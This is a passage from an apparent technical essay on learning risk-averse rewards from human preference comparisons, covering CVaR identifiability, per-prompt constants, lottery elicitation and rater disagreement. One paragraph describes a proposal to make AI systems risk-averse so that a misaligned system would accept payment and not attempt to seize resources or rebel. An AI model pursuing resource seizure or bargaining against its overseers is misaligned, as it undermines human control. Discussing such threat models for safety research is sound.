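The missing zero point and unit matter when the designer compares CVaR with something other than another policy's CVaR. For example, a requirement that CVaR be at least −5 is meaningless if the zero point is arbitrary. The unit also affects the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty's strength β.

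Unlimited data is a strong assumption for the outcomes that CVaR depends on most. Under a logistic link, a catastrophe with a return 20 below a typical trajectory's would win about one comparison in 485 million. With realistic amounts of data it would lose every time, and the maximum-likelihood estimate of its reward would be minus infinity. Designers can prevent this by penalizing extreme rewards, but then the penalty largely determines the catastrophe's estimated reward. Comparing bad trajectories with each other helps. A chain of ten pairs, each with returns that differ by 2, spans the same gap of 20, and the worse trajectory in each pair wins 12% of the time.

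### One unknown constant for each prompt

Preference labels for language models usually compare two responses to the same prompt. These comparisons don't link different prompts, so the rewards for each prompt are known only up to a separate constant. If a reward function r(x, y) for prompt x and response y fits the labels, then r(x, y) + c(x) fits them equally well for any function c, because c(x) cancels out of every comparison.

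The extra term c(x) does not change how policies rank by expected reward, because policies do not choose their prompts and so each one gains the same average of c(x). It may change how they rank by CVaR, depending on how the designer handles prompts. Static CVaR pools all prompts and responses into one return distribution. The literature on risk-averse language models does not seem to discuss how the constants affect pooled CVaR, but a small example shows the problem.

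Suppose there are two equally likely prompts, and each policy always gives the same response to a given prompt. Policy P earns 1 on the first prompt and 3 on the second, and policy Q earns 2 and 1.5. The last two columns add 10 to every reward on the first prompt.

| | P | Q | P, shifted | Q, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards on the two prompts | 1 and 3 | 2 and 1.5 | 11 and 3 | 12 and 1.5 |
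| Mean | 2 | 1.75 | 7 | 6.75 |
| Pooled VaR at 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Pooled CVaR at 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Average of the CVaRs within each prompt | 2 | 1.75 | 7 | 6.75 |

Both versions predict the same labels, with Q's response winning 73% of comparisons on the first prompt and P's winning 82% on the second. P has the higher mean by 0.25 in both. Pooled CVaR and pooled VaR both rank Q higher before the shift and P higher after it. Any added constant above 0.5 is enough to flip the ranking.

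Adding 10 removes the first prompt from both tails, so pooled CVaR compares the policies only on the second prompt, where P is better. Subtracting 10 would make it compare them only on the first. More generally, lowering the constants far enough on any set of prompts with total probability α makes pooled CVaR rank policies by their mean reward on that set alone. If each of two policies has the higher mean on some such set, no number of same-prompt labels can determine which has the higher pooled CVaR.

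One solution is to calculate CVaR for each prompt and average over prompts. Adding c(x) then changes every policy's score by the same amount, as it does with the mean. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this objective, sampling several responses to each prompt and training a network to predict each prompt's tail threshold.

Averaging the within-prompt CVaRs avoids the ambiguity but also changes the objective. In the example, each policy gives only one response per prompt, so it has no tail within a prompt and the average equals the mean. Suppose a model fails on every response to 1% of prompts, earning −100 there and 0 elsewhere. Its average within-prompt CVaR is −1 at every α, while its pooled CVaR at α = 0.01 is −100. A designer who worries about the model failing on whole topics needs the pooled version.

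It isn't always clear which version a paper uses. Liu, Wu and colleagues attribute the within-prompt objective to Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*. But the gradient formula in that paper takes a quantile over a batch of trajectories from different prompts, and its stated aim is to focus training on hazardous prompts, which fits the pooled version. The unknown constants matter less there because Chaudhary and colleagues use an existing reward model and evaluate outputs with sentiment and toxicity scorers, which rate each text on its own and so have no free constant for each prompt.

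The stochastic dominance constraint of Chittepu and colleagues also pools costs over prompts and responses, so it is no safer than CVaR if the costs are learned only from same-prompt comparisons. In the example, neither policy has first-order dominance over the other before the rewards are shifted. Adding 0.75 to every reward for the first prompt leaves all same-prompt comparisons unchanged, but it gives P rewards of 1.75 and 3 and Q rewards of 2.75 and 1.5, so P now dominates.

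To use pooled CVaR, the designer has to fix each prompt's constant relative to the others, for example by assuming a form for the reward. If the reward is −θ times the number of factual errors, same-prompt comparisons determine θ, and responses with equally many errors get equal rewards whatever the prompt. A neural reward model also ends up with a set of constants, but they come from its architecture and training, and same-prompt labels can't test them.

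Raters could instead compare responses to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the theory doesn't forbid this and shows that, if the scores of responses to each prompt are normally distributed, cross-prompt pairs have larger reward differences on average and can produce more reliable labels. Connecting n prompts takes at least n − 1 such comparisons. They may be difficult, since a rater has to decide, for example, whether a poor medical answer is worse than a poor poem. But pooled CVaR depends on how such responses rank, and if raters don't compare them, the ranking is determined by the reward model.

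Comparing every response with a reference response to the same prompt shows how much worse than the reference each response is. This identifies the CVaR of that difference, but not the CVaR of the reward itself. The fixed-reference protocol of Ni and Lai works because every episode starts in the same known state and uses the same reference trajectory, which connects all trajectories in one network of comparisons.

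### With an unknown link function

If raters never make mistakes, their labels give only the order of the trajectories, so any increasing transformation of the rewards fits equally well. The same is true if raters do make mistakes but the link between rewards and choice probabilities may differ from pair to pair in an unknown way.

Suppose two policies, M and N, each have ten equally likely returns. M's two lowest returns are 0 and 10, N's are both 4, and the other eight returns of each policy are 16. Replacing every return with its square root preserves their order, so error-free preference labels stay the same.

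| | M | N | M, square roots | N, square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two worst returns | 0 and 10 | 4 and 4 | 0 and 3.16 | 2 and 2 |
| Mean | 13.8 | 13.6 | 3.52 | 3.6 |
| VaR at 0.2 | 10 | 4 | 3.16 | 2 |
| CVaR at 0.2 | 5 | 4 | 1.58 | 2 |

The rankings by mean and CVaR both reverse. The ranking by VaR never changes, because the quantile of a transformed return is the transformed quantile, so the policy that had the higher quantile still does. The noise-free win rate and first-order dominance don't change either, because they too depend only on the order of returns.

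The frequency of rater errors can help show how far apart two returns are because, as Skalse and colleagues explain, Bradley–Terry noise makes mistakes more frequent when the returns are close. Comparisons without noise don't contain this information.

The designer can use some of this information without knowing the link, provided that the same increasing link applies to all pairs, because a higher probability of winning then means a larger gap. M has the higher CVaR exactly when the gap from 4 to 10 is larger than the gap from 0 to 4, so the designer only needs to check whether 10 beats 4 more often than 4 beats 0. With a logistic link applied to a tenth of the difference, for example, the frequencies would be 65% and 60%. On the square-root scale, the order would be reversed, so these frequencies rule that scale out.

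Comparing other tails requires more than the order of the gaps. Whether a tail of 0, 0 and 10 is better than one of 4, 4 and 4 depends on whether the gap from 4 to 10 is more than twice the gap from 0 to 4. The designer can answer this if suitable trajectories are available to use like the marks on a ruler. If a trajectory is preferred to the one at 4 as often as the one at 4 is preferred to the one at 0, it must lie at 8, and the next mark, found the same way, lies at 12. Since the trajectory at 12 is preferred to the one at 10, the gap from 4 to 10 is less than twice the gap from 0 to 4.

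Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues (2025) note in *ResponseRank* that, under reasonable assumptions, a ranking of comparisons by strength can determine rewards up to a linear transformation. Zhao and colleagues' claim that trajectory rewards can't be estimated without a known link is therefore too broad. It holds for error-free labels, but otherwise a shared link and a rich enough set of trajectories can be enough, even if the link is unknown.

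Kaufmann and colleagues use response times as well as error rates, treating a fast answer as a sign of a strong preference. They rank response times only within groups of similar comparisons, such as those made by a single annotator. In tests with simulated response times, their method matched an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit using 61–83% as much data.

Assuming the wrong link between reward differences and choice probabilities can be worse than admitting that the link is unknown. Suppose raters answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, but the designer fits a plain logistic model. If raters compare each bad trajectory only with a typical one, a trajectory whose reward is 5 below typical loses 94.4% of the time and one 20 below loses 95%. The designer infers gaps of 2.82 and 2.94 instead of 5 and 20.

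One policy returns −20 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise, and another returns −5 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. Their true CVaRs at α = 0.1 are −10 and −5. Under the fitted rewards, the CVaRs are −1.47 and −2.82, so the ranking reverses and the policy that risks −20 comes first. The ranking by mean also reverses. Collecting more labels of the same kind would not reveal the mistake.

### Rewards for single steps

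A trajectory's label depends on its total reward, and many different sets of step rewards give the same totals. Suppose an agent moves at random to state X or state Y and then to the end. The route through X gives rewards of 0 and then 4, and the route through Y gives 4 and then 0. A reward of 2 at every step would give the same total of 4 on both routes.

This is an example of potential shaping. Choose a number Φ for each state and add Φ(new state) − Φ(old state) to the reward of every step. Over a whole trajectory the terms cancel, except for those of the first and last states. In the example, Φ is 2 at X, −2 at Y and zero at the start and the end. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited Bradley–Terry labels on whole trajectories fix step rewards only up to potential shaping with the same Φ at every possible start, and say nothing about steps that the agent can never reach. (With discounted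 rewards, Φ(new state) gets the discount factor as well.)

Zhao and colleagues conclude from this that a risk measure is usable for risk-averse learning only if it depends solely on the rewards of whole trajectories. Two trajectories with the same total reward must count equally, however that reward is spread over their steps. Static CVaR meets this condition because it depends only on the distribution of the total reward. In the example, the total reward is always 4, so static CVaR is 4 at every α and for every choice of Φ.

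A criterion that sums the CVaR of each step's reward fails the condition. At α = 0.5, it gives 0 + 0 = 0 for the original rewards and 2 + 2 = 4 for the even ones, although no trajectory label can distinguish them.

Comparing short clips gives more detail about rewards than comparing whole trajectories. Skalse and colleagues show that if raters compared fragments of every length, including single steps against empty fragments, Bradley–Terry labels would determine the reward of every possible step. Real datasets contain a more limited set of comparisons. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that its clip comparisons leave step rewards undetermined, and it also collects labels for the reasons behind raters' choices.

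### When labels do not fix the best policy

Some ambiguity about single-step rewards changes which policy is best. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proves this in three situations for labels based on summed reward.

The most serious ambiguity arises when episodes vary in length. Adding a constant to the reward of each step doesn't affect comparisons between clips of equal length, but it can change which of two episodes of different lengths has the higher return. Suppose each step has a reward of −1, and one policy always reaches the goal in 3 steps while another always takes 10. Their returns are −3 and −10. Adding 2 per step changes these to 3 and 10, so the slower policy now has the higher return. Because each policy's return is fixed, its mean, VaR and CVaR all equal that return, and the ranking reverses under all three.

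Knox and colleagues found that, without a workaround, learning from summed reward performed catastrophically in grid worlds of this kind. They suggest this weakness partly explains why researchers often force every episode to have the same length. Comparing complete episodes of different lengths would also remove the ambiguity, because the per-step constant then affects the labels.

Their second proof concerns error-free labels. A safe action always gives a reward of 0, and a risky one gives either w or −10 with equal probability. Raters prefer w to 0 and 0 to −10 for every positive w, so their labels are the same whether w is 9 or 11. But the risky action has a lower mean than the safe one if w = 9 and a higher mean if w = 11. CVaR does better than the mean here when α is at most 0.5, because the risky action's CVaR is then −10 for every positive w, and the labels are enough to select the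 safe action. At higher α, the choice depends on w again. At α = 0.9, the risky action is better only if w is above 12.5.

The third proof concerns the discount factor, which reduces the value of later rewards. If raters compare only single steps, their choices contain no information about this factor. But an agent choosing between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 one step later should wait if the factor is 0.9 and take the 1 if it is 0.4. In standard language-model training, each response counts as a single step, so there are no later rewards to discount.

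Knox and colleagues propose that raters judge the quality of decisions instead of summed reward. In their regret model, the rater prefers the clip whose actions sacrifice less expected return relative to the best available actions. They prove that unlimited labels of this kind determine which policies have the highest expected return. In a grid-world delivery task, the model also predicted human raters' choices better than summed reward did. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) generates its simulated labels from regret for this reason. The regret and summed-reward models agree when transitions are deterministic and both trajectories start in the same state and run to the end.

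In random environments, regret labels can lack the information needed to optimize CVaR. Suppose the safe action still gives a reward of 0 and the risky one gives 11 or −10 with equal probability. The risky action has the higher mean, 0.5, so a rater who judges by regret is indifferent between its two outcomes and prefers both to the safe outcome. If the risky action gave 0.6 or 0.4 instead, its mean and the labels would be the same. But its CVaR at α = 0.5 would rise from −10 to 0.4, so the best action under CVaR would be the risky one instead of the safe one.

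## What comparisons reveal about people's own attitude to risk

So far the designer has picked the risk criterion, but a designer might instead want the agent to share the raters' own attitudes to risk. Ordinary preference labels don't reveal these attitudes, because a rater who compares two finished trajectories already knows how both turned out and has no odds to weigh. A reckless passenger and a very cautious one would both rank a smooth drive above a bumpy one and a bumpy one above a crash.

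### The reward scale comes from noise

The numerical scale of Bradley–Terry rewards need not reflect people's attitude to risk, because it comes from how often raters slip up when they watch clips. Suppose the smooth drive beats the bumpy one in 88% of comparisons, and the bumpy one beats the crash in 88%. The fitted rewards are then 4 for the smooth drive, 2 for the bumpy one and 0 for the crash. An agent that maximizes expected reward will treat the bumpy drive as exactly as good as a coin flip between a smooth drive and a crash. No passenger would agree, but the raters were never asked to compare the bumpy drive with that gamble.

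The two scales match if the same function describes both a person's errors and their choices under risk, but that is an extra assumption. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls the learned utility a surrogate for the true reward, and notes that researchers tacitly assume both lead to the same best policy.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give an example with language models. Raters will almost always prefer a response without an obvious spelling mistake to the same response with one, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice. The Bradley–Terry model treats the two improvements as equally large because the choice frequencies are the same.

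One remedy is to ask raters how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. In one study, raters answered this question for more than 25,000 pairs of responses and reported that each pair took only about 6–10% longer. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on ordinary labels.

Payments measure how much better one sure outcome is than another, but they still don't measure a person's attitude to risk. Someone who would pay $5 for one improvement and $10 for another may prefer the first for certain to a coin flip for the second, or the reverse. Whitfill and Slocum prove that maximizing the mean of these amounts selects the best model, but they assume that utility is linear in money and that preferences between models satisfy the independence axiom. Under that axiom, mixing two options with the same third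 option never changes which is better. CVaR violates the axiom, so their assumptions exclude people who judge risk by CVaR.

### Choices between lotteries

Comparisons between lotteries reveal how people weigh good outcomes against bad ones. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities. For a robot, it could be an action shown with its possible results and the odds of each.

Suppose outcomes have agreed values from 0 to 1, and a person is indifferent between a sure 0.5 and a lottery that pays 0 with probability 0.1 and 1 otherwise. If the person follows CVaR with α of at least 0.1, the tail contains all of the zeros and a share α − 0.1 of the ones. The lottery's value is therefore

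(α − 0.1)/α = 1 − 0.1/α

This equals 0.5 when α = 0.2, so one answer is enough to determine the risk level.

But expected utility theory explains the answer equally well, so the answer does not show that the person follows CVaR. Under that theory, people maximize the average of a utility function u, which need not be proportional to the outcome's value. If u(0) = 0, u(0.5) = 0.9 and u(1) = 1, the lottery has an expected utility of 0.9, the same as the sure 0.5. This person weights every probability correctly but gains little extra utility from outcomes above 0.5.

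The two explanations predict different choices when a lottery has a 0.2 chance of paying 0. The worst fifth of its outcomes are all 0, so a person who maximizes CVaR at 0.2 would value it at 0 and swap it for any sure positive amount. Its expected utility is 0.8, not far below the 0.9 of a sure 0.5. If u is linear between its three known points, a person who maximizes expected utility would want a sure 0.44 in exchange.

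That second answer would rule out CVaR at 0.2 but not every spectral risk measure. For example, a weighted average of the mean (5/9) and the CVaR at 0.1 (4/9) also gives 0.5 for the first lottery and 0.44 for the second. The table shows the sure amount equal in value to the lottery under each rule.

| Lottery | CVaR at 0.2 | 5/9 mean + 4/9 CVaR at 0.1 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 with probability 0.1, otherwise 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
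| 0 with probability 0.2, otherwise 1 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 0 with probability 0.1, otherwise 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

The last two columns would agree for every lottery that pays only 0 or 1. On such lotteries, each spectral risk measure gives the same sure amounts as some utility function, so varying only the odds cannot show whether people dislike risk or place little value on extra gains. The third row changes the prize instead, and halving the prize halves the value under any spectral risk measure but not under this utility function.

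A designer can avoid assuming that utility is linear between known points by asking a question that involves only payoffs of 0, 0.5 and 1, whose utilities here are 0, 0.9 and 1. One option pays 0 with probability 0.2 and 1 otherwise. The other pays 0 with probability 0.15 and 0.5 otherwise. CVaR at 0.2 favours the second option, 0.125 to 0, while expected utility favours the first, 0.8 to 0.765.

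In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) face the same ambiguity when they measure language models' risk attitudes. Their lotteries all have even odds, and they acknowledge that a subject who takes a small sure sum may dislike risk or may have little use for a larger sum.

People's choices often fit neither CVaR nor expected utility. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) discusses a case that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Most people prefer a sure $1 million to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Both choices involve trading an 11% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance of $5 million, so no utility function can explain refusing the trade in the first case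 and accepting it in the second.

CVaR of the dollar amount can't explain the pair of choices at any α either. Both long shots have a CVaR of 0 up to α = 0.89, and at higher levels CVaR never gives both popular answers. A weighted sum of CVaR at α = 0.1 (weight 0.8) and the mean (weight 0.2) does give both. The first lottery then scores $998,000, just below the sure million, and the long shots score $100,000 and $22,000.

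### Prospect theory and a simulated robot

Cumulative prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, aims to describe how people actually choose. It measures outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and gives losses extra weight, 2.25 times that of equal gains in their estimates. It also replaces probabilities with decision weights that exaggerate rare, extreme outcomes. One common weighting function is

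w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ)

With γ = 0.61, a 1% chance gets a weight of about 8%. The theory gives extra weight to rare good outcomes as well as rare bad ones, so it can describe someone who buys both insurance and lottery tickets. A spectral risk measure can't describe this person because it never gives a better outcome more weight than a worse one.

In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a reward learner makes the wrong assumption about how people weigh risk. They simulated a robot moving among pedestrians in corridors, doorways, intersections and open spaces. The robot could take seven actions, such as slowing down or turning left. For each action in each scene, they ran 50 random rollouts and recorded five features: distance from pedestrians, how far pedestrians had to deviate, progress, smoothness and collisions.

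Synthetic users compared actions by their full outcome distributions, with Bradley–Terry noise in their choices. Some users followed expected utility, and others followed prospect theory with either Tversky and Kahneman's parameter estimates or a stronger version. One learner assumed expected utility and estimated only the reward weights, while the other assumed prospect theory and estimated its parameters as well.

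When users followed prospect theory, the learner that assumed expected utility chose clearly worse actions in new scenes, and its regret stayed higher as the number of comparisons grew. Tung and colleagues suggest that this learner accounts for cautious choices by distorting the reward. In the lottery example, if a person who follows CVaR at 0.2 is indifferent between a sure 0.5 and the first lottery, an expected-utility learner assigns 0.5 a value of 0.9. It then overvalues the lottery in the table's third row, at 0.45 instead of 0.25. When users did follow expected utility, the expected-utility learner did best, because prospect theory's extra parameters made learning less efficient.

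The study used simulated users, not human subjects. The prospect-theory users chose by the same kind of formula that the successful learner was fitting, so the results show how much a wrong model hurts learning when the right one is available. They don't show that prospect theory describes people who watch robots. Fifty rollouts are also too few to show rare accidents reliably. A collision with a 1% chance per rollout will be missing from about 60% of such batches, and users who see those batches can't react to the risk.

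### Inferring a risk measure from decisions

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goals from observed decisions, usually on the assumption that the person minimizes expected cost. Researchers have extended it to infer risk attitudes too. In *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017) choose a prospect-theory value function in advance and fit its parameters by gradient descent. They tried the method on a grid world and on a model of ride-sharing passengers built from real prices and travel times.

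Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, make the weaker assumption that the person uses some coherent risk measure. Coherent risk measures include CVaR and all other spectral risk measures. Each one is the worst expected value over some set of probability distributions, as in the reweighting formula for CVaR, so the task is to find that set.

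For example, a driver chooses a speed s between 0 and 1. The loss is s² if the car ahead brakes and (1 − s)² if it doesn't. A driver certain that the probability of braking is q would choose s = 1 − q. If the driver chooses 0.3, the loss is larger if the car ahead doesn't brake, so the worst distribution in the driver's set is the one with the lowest probability of braking. If that probability were below 0.7, driving slightly faster would lower the worst expected loss, so every distribution in the set must give braking a probability of at least 0.7.

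Singh and colleagues use linear programming to make this kind of deduction with many outcomes and controls. Each observed decision gives one linear inequality, and the algorithm discards all distributions that violate it. The remaining set always contains the true set, so it can overestimate the person's caution but not underestimate it. They prove that, with enough decisions, the remaining set predicts the person's choices exactly if the cost function is known and strictly convex. In a simulated problem with three random outcomes, about 20 decisions brought the remaining set close to the true one.

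If the costs are also unknown, the cost weights and probabilities appear in the equations only multiplied together. The algorithm can solve for these products, but it can only approximately separate them into costs and risk attitude.

Singh and colleagues asked ten participants to follow an erratic car closely in a driving simulator without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the leading car kept going, accelerated or braked (30% chance each), or changed lanes (10%). Linear programming was impractical for these longer plans, so they used maximum likelihood to fit each person's costs and risk measure to one minute of driving. The fitted model's error in predicting following distance was 22% lower than that of a model that assumed risk neutrality for one very cautious participant, and 2.6% lower for one who appeared risk-neutral.

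The inferred attitudes are hard to interpret because participants didn't know the odds. For the cautious participant, the inferred chance of braking ranged from about 0.5 to 0.85, although the true chance was 0.3. CVaR cannot produce this range from the true odds, because its set of distributions always contains the true one. The participant may have disliked risk or may have thought that the leading car braked more often than it did.

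### Asking about lotteries

Questions with stated odds avoid that problem, and a designer can choose each question based on earlier answers. A person who follows CVaR prefers a lottery that pays 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise to a sure 0.5 exactly when α is greater than 2p. One answer at p = 0.25 therefore shows whether α is above or below 0.5, and each later question can halve the remaining range. Ten accurate answers narrow α to a range of about 0.001.

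*Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal, 2023) extends adaptive questioning to spectral risk measures with unknown costs. The algorithm starts with a finite list of candidates, lowers its confidence in those that fit the answers badly, and looks for a question for which the leading candidates predict different answers. The paper proves that such a question exists for any two candidates if the spectral weights are bounded and there are at least three different outcome values. With only two values, the lottery with the smaller chance of the bad outcome has the lower risk under every spectral risk measure, so the weights cannot be inferred from the answers.

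Random questions also identify the right candidate eventually, but in simulation with 36 candidates they took up to 5,000 rounds, much longer than designed questions. In another test, where the true risk measure was not on the list, the adaptive methods settled on the closest candidate, while random questions did not settle on one. The algorithm has only been tested on a simulated person who never makes mistakes.

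A designer can also keep every spectral risk measure that fits the answers. The first answer in the lottery example, a value of 0.5 for a lottery with a 0.1 chance of 0, means only that the worst tenth of outcomes gets half of the weight. Under the measures that fit this answer, a lottery with a 0.2 chance of 0 is worth anywhere from 0 to 0.44. CVaR at 0.2 gives the lowest value, and the mixture from the table gives the highest. A cautious designer would use the lowest value until another answer narrows the range.

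When a person's answers are inconsistent, there may be no single risk measure that fits them all. To allow for this, Li, Tong and Xu let a person's risk spectrum vary at random in *Randomization of Spectral Risk Measure and Distributional Robustness* (2023). In one of their examples, an investor is more cautious when the economy is weak. They average over the possible spectra, and if the probabilities of those spectra are uncertain, they take the worst average. For a fixed set of probabilities, the average is a spectral risk measure, so algorithms for those measures still apply.

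*Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (Zhang, Delage and Xu, 2026) takes a similar approach to prospect theory, using lottery questions designed to narrow down the value function and the probability weights together, again with simulated answers. Results with real people are likely to be messier. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that hypothetical choices do not predict actual choices, and that different elicitation methods give inconsistent results.

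### Copying a person's attitude or choosing one

Even a perfectly measured risk attitude may not be the right one for the agent. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish proxy agents, which copy their user's attitude, from off-the-shelf tools, whose attitude the developer sets or limits.

An example with two diners shows why an assistant might copy its user's attitude to risk. Both diners value a popular restaurant more than twice as much as a mediocre one, and both think they have a 50% chance of getting a table there. One takes the chance and the other books the mediocre place. An assistant that knows only their tastes and the odds will choose wrongly for one of them. If the user bears the consequences, a developer has little reason to overrule a considered preference for safety or risk.

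The argument is weaker if other people bear the risk. A passenger may accept a higher chance of a crash to save time, but pedestrians nearby haven't agreed to that risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues also raise the possibility that nobody can be held accountable when an agent copies a reckless user and causes harm. Another problem is practical: preference data often comes from paid annotators, whose risk attitudes may not match those of the eventual users.

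Another argument for choosing an agent's attitude to risk is that its goals may turn out to be wrong. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to value each additional unit of resources less than the last. If such a system were misaligned, it would prefer a high chance of a modest payment to a small chance of seizing far more, so people could pay it not to rebel.

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, trained language models to choose according to the utility function u(x) = −exp(−0.01x), where x is in dollars. Under this function, a coin flip between $100 and nothing is worth about $38, so the model should accept a sure $40 instead. It should still prefer a 75% chance of $600 to a sure $5.

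They wrote a description of such an agent's character and trained models to behave as if that description were always in their instructions. On tests that changed the format of the choices, the best Qwen models chose the target option 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46–57% for models trained directly on the original format. Gemma models showed no such advantage, and the larger one was too cautious on every question close to the point of indifference. All four models also became more inclined to choose immediate rewards.

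The target utility function can be too cautious for ordinary work. An agent with this function would refuse a coin flip between losing $70 and winning any sum, however large. That much caution may be reasonable as protection against a rebellious agent, but it is a bad rule for managing a company's budget.

A model will have some attitude to risk even if its developer doesn't choose one. Mikaelson and colleagues offered models a 50% chance of 20 tokens and found the guaranteed amount that each considered equally good. This amount rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.49 for GPT-5.6, close to the lottery's mean of 10. Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse than the other leading models. A user who hands a decision to one of these systems may therefore get a choice that reflects a noticeably different attitude to risk from their own.

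A designer who copies the person's attitude to risk has to avoid counting it twice. Suppose an expected-utility learner has fitted the original choice by assigning rewards of 0, 0.9 and 1 to the outcomes 0, 0.5 and 1. These rewards already include the person's caution. The person would give up a sure 0.5 for a gamble between 0 and 1 if the chance of getting 0 were below 10%. An agent that maximizes CVaR at 0.2 of the same rewards would do so only if that chance were below 2%, because at 2% the gamble's CVaR is 1 − 0.02/0.2 = 0.9, which equals the reward for the sure outcome.

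## What comparisons reveal about disagreement and noise

If raters split evenly between two responses, they may all be indifferent, or half may strongly prefer one response and half the other. A Bradley–Terry fit gives the responses equal rewards in both cases. The difference between the cases matters to a designer who cares about the worst-off people.

Suppose a model always gives response X, and each person's reward is measured relative to response Y. If everyone is indifferent, every reward is 0. If people are divided into two equal camps, the reward might be 4 for those who like X and −4 for those who dislike it. The first camp then picks X 98% of the time and the second 2% of the time, so the labels split 50/50 overall, just as they do in the indifferent population. The mean reward is also 0 in both populations. But CVaR across people, the average reward of the worst-off fraction α,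 is 0 at α = 0.5 in the indifferent population and −4 in the divided one.

### One label per person

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) proves that if each person labels only one pair, even infinitely many people may not be enough to determine the distribution of preferences. In its counterexample, half the population has some reward function and the other half has its negative, so the labels for every pair split evenly, whatever the reward function is.

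Even splits can also hide which opinions go together, as an example in Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, shows. Here is a version with three responses, where Z is worth 0 to everyone:

| Population | Rewards of X, Y and Z | Labels on every pair | CVaR at 0.5, always X | CVaR at 0.5, X or Y at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0, 0, 0 for everyone | 50/50 | 0 | 0 |
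| Bundled | 2, 2, 0 for half; −2, −2, 0 for half | 50/50 | −2 | −2 |
| Opposed | 2, −2, 0 for half; −2, 2, 0 for half | 50/50 | −2 | 0 |

The last column averages each person's reward over the policy's responses before looking for the worst-off half. In the opposed population, everyone gets a response they like half the time and one they dislike half the time, so randomizing protects the worst-off. In the bundled population it does nothing for them. (Randomizing can't raise the static CVaR of single runs above that of the better policy, but here each person's good and bad responses average out.)

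Exact ties of this kind are rare. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues prove that if the population consists of two types, each following its own Bradley–Terry model, comparisons among at least five responses almost always determine both types' rewards and their shares of the population. The exceptions have measure zero, so rewards drawn at random from a continuous distribution have zero probability of being one. Five responses are probably needed because four give only 6 pairwise probabilities for 7 unknowns, while five give 10 probabilities for 9 unknowns. The proof covers only two types, and Fang and colleagues describe Bradley–Terry mixtures in general as notoriously hard to analyze.

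The theorem also assumes that the designer knows the probabilities exactly. Suppose 51% of people give three responses rewards of 4, 0 and −4, and the other 49% give them −4, 0 and 4. Every pair then splits about 51/49, much as it would if everyone were nearly indifferent. The only sign of the disagreement is in the outer pair, where a single Bradley–Terry model fitted to the two neighbouring pairs predicts 51.9% but the true figure is 51.0%. Detecting that gap at two standard errors takes about 35,000 labels on each pair.

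### Three options, repeated questions and abstentions

Asking people to pick their favourite of three responses can reveal differences between populations that pairwise comparisons miss. In the usual extension of the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of choosing a response is proportional to e raised to its reward. Z then gets 33% of choices in the indifferent population, 43% in the bundled one and 12% in the opposed one. In the bundled population, people who dislike both X and Y usually pick Z, whereas in the opposed population everyone likes either X or Y more than Z.

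Chidambaram and colleagues apply a theorem from econometrics to show that one choice per person from three or more options can determine the whole distribution of preferences. The theorem assumes that rewards are linear in known features of the responses, and that these features vary enough and don't depend on who is choosing. It also assumes that the distribution of preferences doesn't have very heavy tails.

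They tested the idea on three simulated personality types, two of which were exact opposites, with one choice per user. For the opposite types, a method that sorted users into clusters predicted preferences with 58% accuracy when trained on three-way choices, compared with 52% and 55% when trained on pairs. For the third type, accuracy was slightly lower with three-way choices (63%) than with pairs (65%). Models trained with the users' true types reached 71–77%, so adding a third option recovered only part of the missing information.

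Another solution is to ask the same person about several pairs. In the bundled population, 40% of people would say they prefer both X and Y to Z, compared with 25% in the indifferent population and 10% in the opposed one. With enough varied comparisons, a designer can work out one person's whole reward function if it is linear, but the number needed grows with the number of parameters.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out what a designer can learn by asking a person the same question twice or by letting people abstain. They don't assume a Bradley–Terry model, but they do assume that people with no preference flip a fair coin when forced to choose. An even split then has three pure explanations:

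| Explanation | Two people disagree | One person gives different answers | People abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses noisily | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two camps hold firm opposite views | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

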